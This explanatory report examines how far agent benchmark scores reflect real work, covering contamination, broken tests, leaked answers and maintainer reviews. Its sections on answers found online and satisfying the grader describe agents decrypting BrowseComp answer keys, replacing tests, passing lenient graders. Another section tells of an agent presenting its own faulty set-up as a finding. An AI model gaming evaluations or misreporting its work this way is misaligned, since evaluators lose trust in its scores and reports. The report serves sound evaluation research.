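When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic continued to publish them for new models, including Mythos Preview in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a newer coding benchmark, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe leaving out tasks that showed signs of memorization.

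Epoch AI still lists results but labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Because of OpenAI's withdrawal, developers can no longer compare all the leading models on it. For example, Anthropic's table in April had a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro but a dash for GPT-5.4.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its maker, the data company Scale AI, took 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and published 731 of them. The other 1,134 are in two unpublished sets, one drawn from companies' private code. The public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI had people add missing details to vague issues.

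The public tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Scale AI expects this to deter developers from training on the code, but the deterrent is only legal, and the repairs are still on the public web. When OpenAI tested SWE-bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

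Scores on SWE-bench Pro are much lower. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Agentpedia, a website that reproduces them from Anthropic's system card. The other figures come from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 points |
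| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 points |

These differences don't measure contamination. SWE-bench Pro requires larger changes, often across several files, so even an agent that had memorized nothing would probably score lower on it. Tasks from private code would be a better test of exposure, but they may also differ in difficulty.

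A day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature. One task requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address. In another, the tests preserve a bug in the original code that makes the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail.

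OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Its engineers judged 24.7% of the tasks broken for reasons other than weak tests. If those tasks can't be passed fairly, the highest fair score is about 75%, and the best models have already exceeded it, as they exceeded the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified.

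### Answers found online

The best-documented case of an agent looking up answers comes from BrowseComp. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark its question came from and then decrypted the stored answers. Unlike an agent that comes across a leaked answer by accident, the model had stopped researching the question and looked for the answer key.

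Correcting for unintended solutions lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by less than one point each. An improved detection system flagged three more such solutions in Opus 4.6's best single-agent run, and Anthropic lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The system also flagged 11 in a multi-agent run. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly. Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent run also had 11 flagged solutions, but its agents answered only five of those questions correctly on the second try. The corrections cover only the cases that the system caught, and an earlier version had missed all of them.

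The answers to GAIA's validation set are public, and agents in Princeton's general-purpose scaffold could access them. This is one reason to trust scores on the withheld questions more.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on six sets of mostly medical questions. They distinguished search results that merely point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. In MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, their main agent found pages of the third kind for nearly a quarter of the questions and answered 97.5% of those correctly. Contamination inflated overall scores by at most 4% on any set, because the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. GAIA and BrowseComp questions appear on far fewer websites than old medical exams,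 so these rates may not apply to them.

Coding agents can also look up answers if the evaluator lets them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that some agents found the existing repair in the project's stored history or on GitHub. CAIS removed the history and blocked GitHub, then compared its results with the developers' own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than Anthropic's 53.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%, lower than OpenAI's 57.7%. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that lookups greatly inflated either developer's score.

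### Satisfying the grader

An agent can also pass without knowing the answer if the grader checks something easier than the task. Empty replies have passed on τ-bench, for example, and agents could replace the tests in SWE-Lancer. Of the four benchmarks in this report, OSWorld is the most exposed to this problem because so many of its tasks have their own grading script, and each script may have its own flaw.

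Exploitation can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. If a task asks an agent to zoom a spreadsheet out "a little bit" and the agent passes by zooming out to 10%, it may have misjudged the phrase or known that the test accepts any reduction. The end state is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to read the record of the run. Some shortcuts, such as filling in blank cells with a script, are legitimate. The published evidence on these four benchmarks consists mostly of single cases, so nobody can say how many points exploitation adds.

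### How well the defences work

Withholding the answers is the most effective way to prevent models from seeing them in training or looking them up during the test, as long as the answers stay secret. GAIA withholds the answers to its test set, but this means outsiders can't check them. Teams can also gradually learn about the test by adjusting their systems in response to their scores. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, although this costs more and requires readers to trust whoever holds the tasks.

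Passwords and encryption keep answers out of ordinary web searches and training data, but Claude Opus 4.6 showed that encryption doesn't stop a capable agent that can obtain the key. A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI developers can find and remove copies from their training data. It works only if copies retain the string and developers filter for it. It doesn't protect SWE-bench Verified, because the repairs are in ordinary code that never contained the string.

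Blocking websites works well for coding tasks, which rarely need the web. For research tasks, the evaluator has to block pages that leak answers without blocking useful ones, and new copies of the answers keep appearing. Anthropic added to its blocklist only after agents had used leaked answers.

Newly written tasks stay out of training data for a while. *LiveBrowseComp* uses such tasks, and agents scored much lower on it than on BrowseComp. But new sets tend to be small, their difficulty varies, and scores from different months are hard to compare. It takes less work to change an old question so that its answer changes too. Anthropic did this with 100 questions about scientific charts, for example by asking for the second-lowest value instead of the second-highest. Three leading models scored higher on the new versions, so they had probably not relied on memorized answers. Software repair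 tasks are much harder to change in this way than chart questions.

Reading transcripts is the only one of these defences that can show how an agent got its answer. OpenAI found the `edit_only` case in GPT-5.2's reasoning, and Anthropic made its BrowseComp corrections after a similar search through records of runs. There are too many runs for people to read, so evaluators use models to flag suspicious ones. On one set of questions, Wang and colleagues' detector had no false positives but missed about one leaked answer in six. A transcript also can't show that a model remembered something if the model never mentions it.

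## What a high score says about real work

An agent that completes 80% of the tasks in a benchmark may not complete about 80% of similar tasks at work, even if the graders are fair and no answers have leaked. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that higher scores don't reliably show that a system is better at knowledge work, because benchmark makers still largely follow the logic of older language-processing tests.

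An agent that scores 80% on a benchmark can be expected to succeed about as often at work only if the tasks resemble those in the benchmark, the people who receive the results accept about the same things as the grader, and the agent gets similar help and feedback.

A different mix of tasks can by itself change a score a lot. GPT-5 scored 69% in Vals AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, where most of the repairs are short. Suppose 20% of a team's bugs took under 15 minutes to fix, 40% took 15 minutes to an hour, and 40% took one to four hours. GPT-5's success rates in those bands were 84%, 65% and 26%, so its overall score would be about 53%. Claude Opus 5 would drop only from 97% to 94%, though the team's users may also describe bugs more vaguely than the benchmark does.

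An agent can get more or less help on a benchmark than it would at work. A benchmark task usually comes with everything the agent needs at the start, which few employers provide. But the agent can rarely show someone a draft and then improve it, which is normal at work.

### Would maintainers merge the repairs?

In March 2026, METR published a study of the second condition, the standard of acceptance. It asked four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, whether they would merge the agents' repairs. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. As a control, they also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had already merged.

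The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would in normal work. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so the researchers told them that the patches had passed tests. The researchers also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which made the review easier on the agents. The main analysis counted a patch as rejected if it failed the benchmark's own tests.

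The maintainers accepted 68% of the human repairs, so an agent that repaired code as well as the original developers would have about 68% of its repairs accepted. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its repairs accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The benchmark's test scores need no such correction, because all the human repairs pass the tests.

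After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still an average of 24.2 points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. If the same proportions held for an agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would merge about 32% of its attempts as submitted, or 46% after the adjustment.

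The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human repairs, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human repairs could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would make the adjusted gap about 16 to 30 points. Even the low end of that range is a large gap.

Fussiness over the last few details doesn't explain the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results. The researchers also had the maintainers rate how close each patch was to one they could merge, and about 85% of the human repairs were at least 80% of the way there. When the researchers counted every patch above roughly that level as a success, the models' scores were again about half their test scores.

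### Why maintainers turned repairs down

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem in the issue or because they broke something else in the project. These patches were incorrect but had passed the tests. The maintainers rejected others for code quality, which the tests don't check, for example because the code was needlessly long or didn't follow the project's conventions.

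The balance between these reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more repairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its repairs also passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its repairs because they rejected the additional ones for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably worse than the Claude models.

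METR also calculated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The test score rose 9.6 points per year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available on release, the difference was 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. These results are not a sound basis for predicting whether later models have closed the gap.

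The study has other important limits. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, and all the agents used the same scaffold. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human repairs, because those repairs were already part of their projects.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas programmers can usually revise a pull request after review and submit it again. The human repairs in the control group were the final versions from that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study is strong evidence that passing the tests was not enough for a merge, but it didn't test whether agents could have fixed their code in response to a reviewer's comments.

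### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. The project began with *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done. Ho chose tasks that should be hard for AI, involving things like long-term planning and taste, and the agents failed all three.

Epoch AI then built a larger collection of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents must gather context, use tools and meet the same standard as an employee. Evaluators check their work against a rubric, a list of things it must get right. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be willing to hand the task over to the agent.

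In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. As Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the employee standard. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short, although they lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the six models in the previous round, in October. Each met 65% of the rubric items on average across five categories of work. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgment.

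In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

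The 65% is a partial score, so it doesn't mean the agents can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that agents may be meeting the easier items, such as suggesting promising research directions, and missing the harder ones, such as turning a direction into an experiment. They say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

That is a demanding standard, because employees' first drafts often need revision too. The choice of tasks also keeps the scores down. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and that step is now partly automated. If a test drops tasks once agents can do them, its average score will understate how much of the original work they can do.

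### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects from many fields, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animate its features in five clips. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for certain instruments. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

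The agent receives the client's brief and any files the freelancer had. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers had tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

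The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of only 2.5%. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

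The projects in the index cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% doesn't mean that it can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to people, work whose results take time to appear, and work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a browser, such as the server side of a website. As a result, the index consists mostly of multimedia work like design and video.

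The automation rate also counts a $50 project the same as a $10,000 one. The median project cost $200 and the average was $633, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total value. A second measure, autoflation, takes price into account. It is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if a client uses an agent wherever one succeeds at a lower price. Suppose two projects are worth $200 and $1,000, and an agent completes only the first, for $20. The total falls from $1,200 to $1,020, so autoflation is 15%, although the automation rate is 50%. Autoflation leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on finding out which attempts failed.

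That checking can take skill. In one project, the agent had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice.

### One model, five very different scores

Claude Fable 5 has published results on three of the four main benchmarks compared here, on the Remote Labor Index, and on AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built to resemble long office projects. The tasks in AA-Briefcase build on one another from week to week and require work such as financial models and board presentations. The agent has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

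| Test | What counts as success | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The repair passes the project's tests | 95.0% |
| BrowseComp | The answer matches the stored one | 87.4% |
| OSWorld | The end state passes the grading script | 86.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | People judge the work at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | The work meets every criterion | 3% |

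The scaffolds and budgets differed, but not by enough to explain a range this wide. The last two tests have both longer tasks and stricter standards, so the table can't show how much each matters. The 3% would be higher with a more lenient standard, since Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual criteria than any other model tested.

Even tests that aim to measure economically valuable work produce very different scores. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the Remote Labor Index with two others. In February 2026, the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 74% on GDPval, which has tasks from 44 occupations. The 74% includes ties with human professionals.

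Task length doesn't fully explain such differences. Agents complete fewer of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate doesn't fall as the time professionals took rises. The Center for AI Safety cites music transcription, which can be quick for a skilled person but was too hard for the models it tested. The same models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. An employer can't assume that an agent will manage a task just because it is short.

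### How scores can understate ability

The evidence so far suggests that benchmark scores make agents look more useful than they are. Scores can also make agents look less useful than they are, for example when a broken task is impossible to complete, because failing it lowers the score without showing a weakness in the agent.

A bad test set-up can also make agents look less able than they are. Brand and Burnham report that in the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour for projects that took people an average of 29 hours, and had little of the software they needed. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one.

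Some of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% surely comes from these changes, but probably not most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first major improvements to the set-up. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same type of scaffold. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project instead of $50, but it also costs more per token, and the evaluators set the limits so that agents would rarely reach them.

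Agents may also do better with feedback. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results but doesn't say by how much. A human reviewer who knows what the client wants might help more. The improvement is a good reason to think that METR's single-attempt results understate what agents could have done with a maintainer's comments.

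Low scores also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, the abstract of *Remote Labor Index* described agents as performing "near the floor". Thirteen months later, the best agent matched or beat the professional on about two in five projects.

### Which inferences hold up

A high score is good evidence that an agent has the skill being tested, provided that it didn't get the answers from memory or a leak. An agent that completes hundreds of different desktop tasks can operate desktop programs. Failure is weaker evidence that the agent lacks the skill, because the cause may be the scaffold, the budget or the task itself.

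Scores are also useful for ranking models, at least when the models ran under the same conditions and the gap between them is large. A ranking can be sound even when the percentages are wrong, as the Center for AI Safety found when it tested an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index. The researchers adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then used it on two newer ones. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. But its ranking of all the models closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

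Even a ranking may not hold under a different standard. In METR's study, the time horizons based on tests were 39 minutes for GPT-5, 35 for Claude Opus 4 and 31 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The maintainers' judgments reversed that order, giving 2, 4 and 6 minutes respectively. These estimates are noisy, but the reversal fits the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both standards.

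A rising score on a realistic benchmark probably means agents are becoming more useful. Brand and Burnham expect this of all three benchmarks they review, but they don't think even very high scores would mean agents could replace whole jobs, because the tasks come with clear instructions and are separate from the rest of a company's work. Instead, they expect people to spend less time doing such tasks and more time planning and delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already do.

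An employer can't learn from a benchmark score what percentage of its own tasks an agent would do acceptably. To find out, the employer has to try the agent on a sample of those tasks and have the people who normally approve the work judge the results. It helps to mix in some work by employees without identifying it, as METR did. Otherwise, if the judges accept 60% of the agent's work, the employer can't tell whether the agent is weak or the judges are strict.
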